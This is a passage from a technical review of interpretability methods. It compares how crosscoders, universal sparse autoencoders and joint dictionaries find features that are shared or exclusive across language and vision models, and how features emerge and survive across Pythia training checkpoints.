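With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at n = 0, so the crosscoder's latent appears exclusive to the chat model even though the base model has the same feature at a tenth of the strength.

In latent decoupling, two latents, one exclusive to each model, represent a feature that one shared latent could represent. If the feature has length 1 in both models, a shared latent incurs a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two exclusive latents that always fire together incur the same total penalty. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in practice, with a decoder cosine of 1.

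A BatchTopK crosscoder should reduce both problems. It has no penalty that shrinks decoder vectors, and its limit on the number of active latents discourages using two latents where one shared latent would do.

Minder and colleagues checked each latent that seemed exclusive to the chat model for traces in the base model. They scaled the latent's contribution to best fit the base model's reconstruction error, then separately scaled it to best fit the base model's reconstruction. A good fit to the error indicates shrinkage, and a good fit to the reconstruction indicates decoupling.

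They applied this test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. An L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the test. A BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer such latents, and most of them passed. The 3,176 BatchTopK latents whose decoder norms leaned most toward the chat model included more that were truly specific to it than the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 did.

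The BatchTopK latents also accounted for more of the difference in behaviour between the two models. Minder and colleagues added groups of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how closely the resulting predictions matched the chat model's. Near the start of a response, the half of the BatchTopK latents whose decoder norms leaned most towards the chat model closed 50% of the gap in predictions, and the other half closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the half with the more extreme norms did slightly worse than the other half. At least for this pair of models, the relative decoder norm is a better guide to which latents affect chat behaviour in a BatchTopK crosscoder than in an L1 crosscoder, where it is a poor one.

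Comparing a model with itself is one check for false exclusives. Fujisawa and Kondo (2026), in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, trained 12 crosscoders on pairs of identical activations, and none produced a latent specific to one side. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes over time, also trains a null crosscoder as a control. It accepts a comparison only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many specific latents as the null one.

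Fujisawa and Kondo then compared Qwen3-4B with a version fine-tuned on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The latents specific to one model recurred in crosscoders trained with different random seeds, but removing them did not affect the mathematics task measurably more than a random control of matched size did. So a difference between two models can be reproducible without explaining the behaviour researchers want to understand.

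### Reserving latents for each model

The bias towards shared latents matters even more when the models have different architectures and researchers don't know what differences to expect. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the dictionary into three parts before training. One part can reconstruct only model A's activations, another only model B's, and the third both. A latent in either of the first two parts has no decoder for the other model, so training can't make it shared to reduce that model's reconstruction error.

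They first tested this on artificial activations with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model. They applied a random transformation to the concept directions in model B to imitate a difference in architecture. The partitioned crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with forced shared latents, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, which supports the explanation that the objective favours sharing.

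The partitioned crosscoder also produced more false positives in most settings, including shared concepts that it labelled exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is acceptable in a safety audit, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than investigating a false one. But because the researcher sets the number of exclusive latents in advance, that number no longer measures how much the models differ. Even if the two models were identical, their reserved parts could contain duplicates of the same features. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes learning the division during training, with a gate that assigns each latent to the shared or private part.

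Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, reserving 5% of the dictionary's 131,072 latents for features exclusive to one model. In Qwen, they found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for the official positions on Taiwan and Hong Kong. In Llama, they found one for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the party-alignment latent made Qwen's answers resemble propaganda, and weakening it made Qwen give a more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square instead of refusing to discuss it.

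To check without relying on the crosscoder that such latents were exclusive to one model, they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used the map to transfer a latent's decoder direction to the other model, steered both models, and had an AI judge compare the results. All the political latents they highlight received the highest score for exclusivity. The results could also differ because the map was poor for that direction, so the scores support exclusivity but don't prove it.

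A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, found GPT-OSS latents for identifying as ChatGPT and for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. It also found another party-alignment latent in the DeepSeek model, but this is only a partial replication because DeepSeek built that model from the base version of Qwen3-8B.

These examples are selected successes, and most of the latents labelled exclusive did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Some also depended on the crosscoder's seed. Across three runs of the Llama–Qwen comparison, the broad party-alignment latent appeared in all three, while the American exceptionalism latent and the narrower Chinese ones each appeared in two. "Exclusive" also refers only to how a model represents something. Llama may well be able to describe the Chinese Communist Party's positions without having a direction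 that works like Qwen's.

### Mixture-of-experts and dense models

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many smaller networks. The researchers trained both five-layer models on the same data, about 1 billion tokens of scientific papers, code and children's-style stories. They then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the third layer, with some latents forced to be shared between the models.

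The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance. It had 910 latents labelled exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared. But the decoder norms did not form the three clear groups that earlier studies had found when comparing base and fine-tuned models, so these counts depend heavily on where the boundaries between the labels lie.

The mixture-of-experts study by Chaudhari and colleagues used very loose boundaries for calling a latent exclusive to one model. Chaudhari and colleagues used the same measure as Minder and colleagues, which divides the difference between the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors by the larger length and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Minder and colleagues called a latent exclusive above 0.9 or below 0.1, where the shorter vector is at most 20% as long as the longer one. Chaudhari and colleagues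 used 0.7 and 0.3, which allow up to 60%, so many of their "exclusive" latents could contribute substantially to both models.

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts model learns fewer but more specialized features. The evidence is weak. They compared only one model of each kind, so the difference between 910 and 3,226 could reflect the model seeds or the crosscoder's training instead of the architecture. The latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model also fired more often than the shared ones, though one would expect specialized features to fire less often.

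They also took it as a sign that a standard crosscoder exaggerates sharing when it labelled many latents as shared although their decoder directions in the two models had cosines near zero. But separately trained models have different coordinate systems, so even a perfectly shared feature could have a cosine of zero. The same problem affects the forced shared latents, which must add the same vector to both models. This may be why the 10–20% penalty that worked for fine-tuned models gave poor reconstructions here, and they had to raise it to about 70%.

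### Rotating activations first

One way to make the coordinates comparable is to rotate one model's activations onto the other's before training. Given both models' activations on the same text, Procrustes analysis finds the rotation R that minimizes the total of

‖Rxᴬ − xᴮ‖²

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine Pythia 70M models trained from different seeds and gives evidence that rotating the activations removes much of the difference between them. After the best rotation between two models, an SAE trained on one could reconstruct the other's activations with an explained variance of 0.85 to 0.99, depending on the layer. These best rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

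Researchers could use the same rotation before training a joint dictionary on two models that differ only in their seeds. This could provide the baseline that the mixture-of-experts comparison lacks, because any latents exclusive to one model must come from the model seeds or from the dictionary's training.

Rotating model A's activations to align with model B's does not change what an ordinary crosscoder can represent. If the crosscoder's encoder and decoder for model A rotate too, every coefficient, error and decoder length stays the same, as does the loss. But alignment makes decoder cosines between the models meaningful, makes it reasonable to force latents to be shared, and may start training closer to a good solution. If the two models are not related by a rotation, some mismatch will remain.

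### Universal SAEs on vision models

In a crosscoder, all the models together determine when a latent fires, so whether they would agree separately remains unknown. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, use one model at a time instead. At each training step, a universal SAE does the following:

1. Pick one model at random and encode its activations with that model's own encoder.
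2. Use the resulting coefficients to reconstruct the activations of every model on the same images.
3. Add up the errors and update the chosen model's encoder and decoder.

If latent 500 stood for dogs in one encoder and for the colour blue in another, no decoder could reconstruct well from both. Training therefore pushes the encoders to use the same latent for the same concept.

The group trained a universal SAE with 6,144 latents on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT (a vision transformer trained to classify images). Coefficients computed from a model's own activations explained 59–77% of the variance in those activations, compared with 25–45% for coefficients computed from another model. The models therefore share information, but one model's coefficients miss much of the variance in another.

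Thasarathan and colleagues measured how universal a latent is by calculating how evenly its firing was spread across the three models. The score is 1 if the latent fires equally often for all three and 0 if it fires for only one. More than 1,000 latents scored close to 1. Another cluster scored around 0.6, about the score of a latent that fires equally often for two models and never for the third (log 2 / log 3 ≈ 0.63).

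They also report that universal concepts are more important. The number of times a latent fired in all three models at once had a correlation of 0.63 with its importance to the reconstruction, and of 0.89 among latents that did so more than 1,000 times. Part of this correlation is automatic, because their measure of importance uses the square of the latent's average activation. A latent that fires ten times as often at the same strength is 100 times as important, and it will also fire in all three models ten times as often, even if the share of its firings common to all three is no higher. That share is better evidence. It was 50–80% for the 100 most important latents and lower for less important ones, though even this could partly follow from the training objective, which rewards latents that help reconstruct every model.

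Some latents fired only in DINOv2. They responded to lines converging on a vanishing point, tilted views, background slopes, and the corners and upper faces of box-like objects. It is plausible that only DINOv2 represents these features, because its training rewards consistent representations of different crops of the same image. But the encoders for SigLIP and ViT may have failed to learn these latents. Simple classifiers trained on those two models' activations could show whether they also represent perspective.

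Depending on the model, 23% to 38% of the universal SAE's latents had a decoder cosine similarity above 0.5 with their match in an SAE trained on that model alone. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. But retraining alone could explain much of the mismatch. When Fel and colleagues retrained ordinary TopK SAEs on DINOv2 with new seeds, the average cosine similarity between matched latents was only 0.54.

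### Joint training compared with matching afterwards

Lan and colleagues matched latents after training, but separate SAEs can divide the same feature differently. A joint dictionary divides a shared feature the same way for all the models, and researchers can label each latent once. Lindsey and colleagues point out that grouping similar latents after training is difficult partly because SAE training is random, whereas a crosscoder groups them during training.

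A drawback of joint training is that agreement between the models is no longer independent evidence that features recur. A crosscoder gives the models identical coefficients by design. *SPARC* (2025) gives each model its own coefficients, but it makes the models look more alike by requiring them to use the same active latents and by training each model's coefficients to reconstruct the other models' activations.

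Ognev and colleagues tested how much this matters by choosing each model's active latents from that model's activations alone. Across their four language models, SPARC's average explained variance fell from 0.73 to 0.61, and for Gemma 3 it fell from 0.63 to 0.25. SPARC's latents correlated more strongly across models than SharedSAE's when latents were chosen jointly, but less strongly when they were chosen separately. SharedSAE's explained variance was 0.80 either way, compared with 0.83 for separate SAEs. Choosing latents separately hurt SharedSAE less because half of its training steps had used a single model's activations to choose the latents for all four.

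Even then, latents that fired similarly across models did not necessarily affect the models' outputs in similar ways. Scores for how well a description fitted a latent's activity correlated at about 0.9 between models, but scores based on the latent's effect on the model's output correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46.

Adding a new model to a finished dictionary is a somewhat harder test. Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on three of the four models, froze the shared latents, and then trained only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. Averaged over the four choices of held-out model, the added model reached 98% of the explained variance of its own separate SAE, and its latents correlated with those of the other models as strongly as if it had been included from the start. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) instead mapped several models' activations into a common space and trained one SAE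 there. On the same input, two models' 32 strongest latents had a Jaccard overlap (the number in common divided by the number of distinct latents across both sets) of about 0.6, which means that about 24 of the 32 were the same. The overlap was no lower for a model left out of the SAE's training.

These results are good evidence that new models carry much of the information in the shared latents, but weaker evidence that the new models would have produced the same features on their own, because researchers trained the new encoders or mappings to fit the existing space. An untrained network would be a useful control too, since an encoder trained on one might still learn to activate many of the simpler latents correctly from the current word alone.

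Joint training also leaves the results dependent on the dictionary's random seed. Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE from three seeds and found that explained variance differed by at most 0.003, but two dictionaries can reconstruct equally well with different latents. Some political latents appeared in only two of three runs of the Llama–Qwen crosscoder, so the choice of seed can affect claims about differences between models. The evidence for a difference would be much stronger than either method can give alone if a latent were exclusive to one model in nearly every joint run and also had no counterpart when researchers matched several separate SAEs for each model.

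## Following features through a model's training

In the Pythia models, which most of these studies use, features change fastest in roughly the first 1% of training. Features tied to single tokens tend to appear first, and more abstract ones later. It is less clear how many individual features survive from one checkpoint to the next, because some would seem to disappear even if the model had not changed.

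### Three designs and the control they need

The most direct method is to train a new SAE at each checkpoint and then match the latents. Disagreement between SAE runs can then look like change in the model. Suppose a model had stopped learning, and researchers trained six SAEs on it from different seeds and matched each to the next. Gerasimov and colleagues found an average reappearance probability of about 0.75 in GPT-2. If every latent had that chance at each of the five steps, only 24% of the first SAE's latents would be matched through all five. The real share would be higher, because about half the latents recur in nearly every run. But the remaining latents would be the ones that SAEs learn from any seed, and they would look like a permanent core of the model.

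A second design starts each SAE from the weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE. Each latent keeps its index, so latents don't need to be matched across checkpoints, and each new SAE needs much less training. But a latent may stay near its old direction only because that training was brief, which can make the model's features look more stable than they are. If a latent's meaning changes, it is also hard to tell whether the model's feature changed or the SAE reused the latent for a different feature.

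The third design trains one dictionary, usually a crosscoder, on all the checkpoints. This builds in the correspondence that researchers want to test. All the checkpoints share one list of coefficients, so a late checkpoint can help determine when a latent fires in an early one. Suppose the final model has a feature for plural nouns that name people, such as "students" and "bloggers". An early model might represent these only as separate words, but its activations on them still have some average direction. The crosscoder can match the latent's decoder direction for the early checkpoint to this average, so the feature seems to exist before the model has learned it.

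Each design needs a comparison in which the model stays the same. For fresh SAEs, that means training two from different seeds on one checkpoint, just as comparisons between models need two SAEs for each model. For an SAE carried forward, researchers could keep training it on the same checkpoint for as long as they would on the next one, and see how far the latents move. For a crosscoder, they could include one checkpoint twice, and also retrain the crosscoder from another seed to see whether each feature has the same history.

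### From tokens to concepts

Researchers can avoid the matching problem by comparing the kinds of features each checkpoint has, without following individual features. Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, trained a new TopK SAE at each of six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter Japanese–English model, from step 10 to step 988,240. They classified all 32,768 latents at each checkpoint by the language of the texts that activated them most, and judged by hand how abstract the first 100 were.

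Early in training, most latents fired on both languages but with no clear pattern. By the middle checkpoints, more of them fired on only one language, often on a single word such as "known". Towards the end, the share that fired on both languages rose again, but these latents now often had the same meaning in both, such as one that fired on phrases that define a term.

These proportions probably vary less between seeds than individual latents do, though there was only one SAE per checkpoint. The judgments of abstractness are less precise, because with 100 latents, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

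In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on successive checkpoints of several Pythia and GPT-2 models, starting each one from the SAE before it. In their main example, on Pythia 410M, they trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens and each later one on 5 or 15 million. Some latents for single tokens were present before the model was trained, which fits the earlier finding that SAEs learn such latents even from random networks. Other latents looked like noise at first and later came to represent a word or a concept.

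They also measured how features form with a method that avoids the problem of shared starting weights. For each latent at the final checkpoint, they took the 25 tokens in context that activated it most. At every earlier checkpoint, they computed the average cosine similarity between the model's activations on those tokens and subtracted the same average for random tokens.

The score was high from the start for single-token features and mostly rose gradually for concepts. This method uses only the final SAE to choose the examples, so the result doesn't depend on how the earlier SAEs began. But the method covers only features that exist at the end, so it can't detect any that vanished.

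Xu and colleagues also ran a check in which they started from the final SAE and worked backwards through the checkpoints. The overall curves looked much the same, so it is unlikely that early features had used up the SAE's capacity. But the backward series also passes weights from one checkpoint to the next, so it can't show how much continuity passing weights creates. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that two SAEs trained on the same activations can diverge, and that it isn't feasible to track every early feature consistently.

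*Crosscoding Through Time* adds a measure of how much each feature matters for a task. It uses models with about 1 billion parameters and tests subject–verb agreement, for instance whether "The octopi" continues with "have" or "has". A latent's indirect effect (IE) is the change in the gap between the two verbs' log-probabilities when the latent is set to zero. For two checkpoints, the relative indirect effect is

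|IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|)

With three checkpoints, each is scored by its share of the total effect. In Pythia 1B, a latent for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens, so almost all of its effect on agreement was at the last checkpoint. Because the scores use absolute values, they don't show the direction of the effect. A latent that helps at one of two checkpoints and does equal harm at the other scores 0.5, the same as one whose effect doesn't change.

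The study estimated these effects from gradients and then checked them by removing latents. In most comparisons, the relative effect was better than decoder lengths at predicting which checkpoint the removal would harm more. For one type of sentence in Pythia, comparing the checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, the rank correlation was 0.96 for the relative effect and 0.69 for decoder lengths.

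The latents that mattered early included detectors for word fragments such as "-ans" and "-ists". By 4 billion tokens, one latent detected plural nouns that name people, and by 286 billion, one detected nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions". Many of the 100 most important latents mattered at both of the later checkpoints, but others mattered at only one, so the features behind a skill can keep changing after accuracy has levelled off, as it had here.

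A feature can be present even when its share is near zero. One latent for "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at three checkpoints. The model is more likely to have used other features for agreement at the middle checkpoint than to have forgotten the word and learned it again. These crosscoders also used an L1 penalty, which Minder and colleagues found can erase a feature from the model that uses it less. Some features that seem to emerge late may therefore have existed earlier in a weaker form.

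In BLOOM, a multilingual model, the latents important for number agreement overlapped much more among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese at the end of training than at the middle checkpoint. Hindi and Arabic overlapped less with the others. This broadly agrees with the Japanese–English results, despite the different design and model. But some multilingual latents were already important at the first of the three checkpoints. For example, a latent for relative pronouns in five languages had shares of 0.35, 0.32 and 0.32 across the checkpoints.

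Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, also used crosscoders and found the same order. Most features began to form around one point in training, and more complex ones emerged later. In the conference version, they connect this with earlier evidence that transformers learn in two stages, which they call a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase.

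### Births, deaths and survival

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) followed individual features by training fresh TopK SAEs on four layers of Pythia 160M and 410M at seven checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000. They matched latents between neighbouring checkpoints by Hungarian matching on activation correlation and accepted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. They counted an unmatched latent as a birth if it became active and as a death if it stopped being active.

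They report that features emerge, die and reorganize about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Their detailed counts give broad features more weight, because each birth or death counts once for every sample token on which it occurs. Dividing these counts by the number of training steps gives an even steeper fall:

| Training steps | 160M, births per step | 160M, deaths per step | 410M, births per step | 410M, deaths per step |
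|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 1,288 | 225 | 1,414 | 306 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 17 | 9 | 32 | 13 |
| 10,000 to 143,000 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Part of this fall would occur even in a model that never changed. If each new SAE produced the same number of false births, dividing by longer intervals would lower the rate about 33-fold between the first row and the last. In Pythia 160M, the rate fell about 1,900-fold. Births per comparison also fell, from 1.3 million to about 23,000, so the slowdown is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

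Features that fired more broadly were much more likely to survive. In Pythia 160M, 43% of the broadest quarter of features active at step 1,000 lasted to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. In Pythia 410M, the shares were 38% and 0.4%. But SAE training alone could produce a similar gap. Across Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs for one fixed model, the most frequent latents recurred in every run and the rarest in none.

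The SAEs' short training makes this explanation more plausible. Each SAE was trained on at most about 256,000 tokens, nearly 4,000 times fewer than the SAEs in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment. With 49,152 latents and k = 32 in the smaller model, each latent was active about 170 times on average during training. Ghosh and colleagues found that even after 5 million tokens, only 2% of BatchTopK latents closely matched those of a fully trained SAE.

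Stecher and colleagues also counted a latent as active only if it fired on at least 0.5% of tokens. At the final checkpoint, only 2,408 of the almost 200,000 latents in the four Pythia 160M layers met this threshold. A latent could also be counted as "born" merely because its firing rate rose from 0.4% to 0.6%.

The paper's main claim concerns a small group of features it calls carriers, which remain stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia 160M had 51 carriers, 73% of which existed by step 1,000, and Pythia 410M had 49, of which 59% existed by then. The definition favours early features, because one that appears after step 40,000 can't be present at four checkpoints. When the researchers required all six, every carrier dated from step 1,000 or earlier, as the stricter rule guarantees.

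Removing all the carriers at once raised Pythia 160M's prediction loss by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for a similar number of equally broad but shorter-lived features, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The difference was clearer in Pythia 410M, where the loss rose by 0.52 and 0.14 respectively. In Pythia 160M, the effect came almost entirely from 19 carriers that are hard to interpret, many of which respond to damaged characters or fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean text. Removing the other 32 had no measurable effect.

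In robustness checks, repeating the analysis with three more seeds for Pythia 160M and two more for Pythia 410M changed the number of carriers by at most 12%. But a stable number doesn't show that the same features recur, and the paper doesn't specify whether the seeds were for the SAEs or the language models. It also doesn't report how many latents match between two seeds at the same checkpoint, which is the most important comparison for interpreting its survival rates.

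One event does seem to be a real change in the model. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active latents in the last layer of Pythia 160M fell from 612 to 39. Training the final SAE on ten times as much data left the number of active latents almost unchanged. The layer's activations, measured without an SAE, also changed. Their largest values fell from 108 to 15, and they came to occupy far fewer dimensions. The change did not show in the model's overall loss, which kept falling throughout.

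### Meaning can settle before direction

Xu and colleagues compared each latent's decoder direction with its final direction and found that most directions drifted substantially. Many kept moving after the latent's meaning had stabilized. Carrying an SAE forward from one checkpoint to the next should make latents move less, so drift is better evidence of change than stability would be of constancy. Still, some of the movement may come from the additional SAE training at each checkpoint.

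Fresh SAEs gave a similar result. At step 1,000, the carriers' firing patterns already correlated strongly with their final patterns, but their decoder directions were almost unrelated to their final directions. The method partly selects for this difference, because it required matches to have similar activations but not similar directions.

A gradual rotation of all of a layer's activations would change every decoder direction without changing any feature's meaning, so neither result shows that features move independently. Researchers could test this by finding the rotation that best aligns two checkpoints, as one earlier study did for Pythia models trained from different seeds, and measuring how much drift remains.

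### One dictionary for 32 checkpoints

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies a joint dictionary to the weights of the unembedding matrix instead of to activations. This matrix converts a model's final hidden state into a score for each possible next token. It has one row per token, and the dictionary reconstructs every row at 32 checkpoints. A feature here is a direction shared by the output weights of a group of tokens, so it isn't directly comparable to a feature of a middle layer.

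On Pythia 160M, they compared a joint dictionary of 8,192 latents with 32 separate SAEs of the same size:

| | Joint dictionary | Separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.78 | 0.73–0.82 |
| Active latents per row | about 204 | 925–1,150 |
| Parameters | 403 million in total | 12.6 million each |

The joint dictionary fitted the weights about as well with roughly a fifth as many active latents and the same total number of parameters (32 × 12.6 million is 403 million). This shows that a common set of latents can describe all of training efficiently, but not that separate SAEs would find the same latents at each checkpoint.

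Another experiment shows that whether a feature seems to vanish during training can depend strongly on which checkpoints the joint dictionary is fitted to. He et al. classified features by how the length of their decoder vector changed during training. In Pythia 1B, 24% were strong early and then decayed. When they fitted a new dictionary for the same model using only checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share fell to 0.02%. When judged only from step 256 onwards, 25% of the original features still counted as early-decaying, so leaving out their earlier histories doesn't explain the fall.

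With the same settings, the share of each type varied by only about one percentage point between seeds, so retraining the dictionary from another seed would not have revealed how heavily the estimate depended on the design.

The timing of the main change was more robust. In all three Pythia models, several measures of change peaked together between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. Twenty of the 21 dictionaries fitted to Pythia gave this window. Measures of how far the matrix moved, which need no dictionary, peaked slightly earlier, by step 512.

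### How early features are in place

Results for Pythia agree fairly well on when the fastest change happens. Each training step covers about 2 million tokens, so the crosscoder checkpoints at 128 million and 4 billion tokens correspond to about steps 64 and 2,000. Between these checkpoints, Pythia 1B's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from near chance to over 90%. The main change in the unembedding matrix also happened in this period. Most of the carriers existed by step 1,000, but the life-history study had no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, so it can't show when in that interval they appeared.

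These confirmations are not fully independent, because the Pythia models share the same training data in the same order. In OLMo 2 7B, the unembedding matrix changed most at about 1% to 3% of the first stage of training, but this peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance. Training settings can shift the timing. In models with 31 million parameters, He and colleagues raised the learning rate of only the unembedding matrix. Each fourfold increase roughly halved the number of training steps before the median feature peaked, with little effect on the final loss.

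Most of the final features need not be in place after an early burst of change. The carriers were only 2% of Pythia 160M's active latents at the end of training. Ge and colleagues date when most features begin to form, which may be well before they are complete. In the studies that distinguish concepts from single-token features, concepts continue to develop later in training.

The date assigned to a feature also depends on whether researchers measure the model's internal activations or its output. At step 512 of Pythia 6.9B's training, a linear classifier could identify almost perfectly from the final hidden states whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance because its unembedding matrix did not yet use that information. Indirect effects are measured at the output, so they could date a feature later than the model acquires it.

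The evidence on whether early features survive is mixed, partly because the studies define survival differently. Latents for single tokens often kept their meaning throughout training in the carried-forward SAEs, but similar latents in the crosscoders became less important for subject–verb agreement. Both findings can be true, since a model may keep a feature for a word ending but stop relying on it to choose a verb.

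### Whether larger models differ

In Pythia 160M and 410M, births fell and broad features survived in much the same way. Xu and colleagues also found the same general phases in Pythia models from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Only the unembedding study suggests a large difference. With the same sparsity setting, the shares for three models were:

| Model | Latents | Strong early, then decaying | Persistent | Late-emerging |
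|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 24,576 | 43% | 7% | 50% |
| Pythia 1B | 24,576 | 24% | 64% | 11% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32,768 | 0% | 98% | 2% |

The share of persistent features depends heavily on the dictionary's settings, so He and colleagues don't attribute the differences in the table to the models alone. The table therefore isn't enough to conclude that features last longer in larger models. In a dictionary of 8,192 latents for Pythia 160M, raising the sparsity penalty from 0.4 to 1.8 increased the persistent share from 1% to 83%. The dictionaries in the table also differ in latents per dimension, from 32 in the smallest model to 8 in the largest. That ratio can't explain the whole gap between models, since a 160M dictionary with about 11 latents per dimension had under 1% persistent features, while the 1B dictionary with 12 had 64%.
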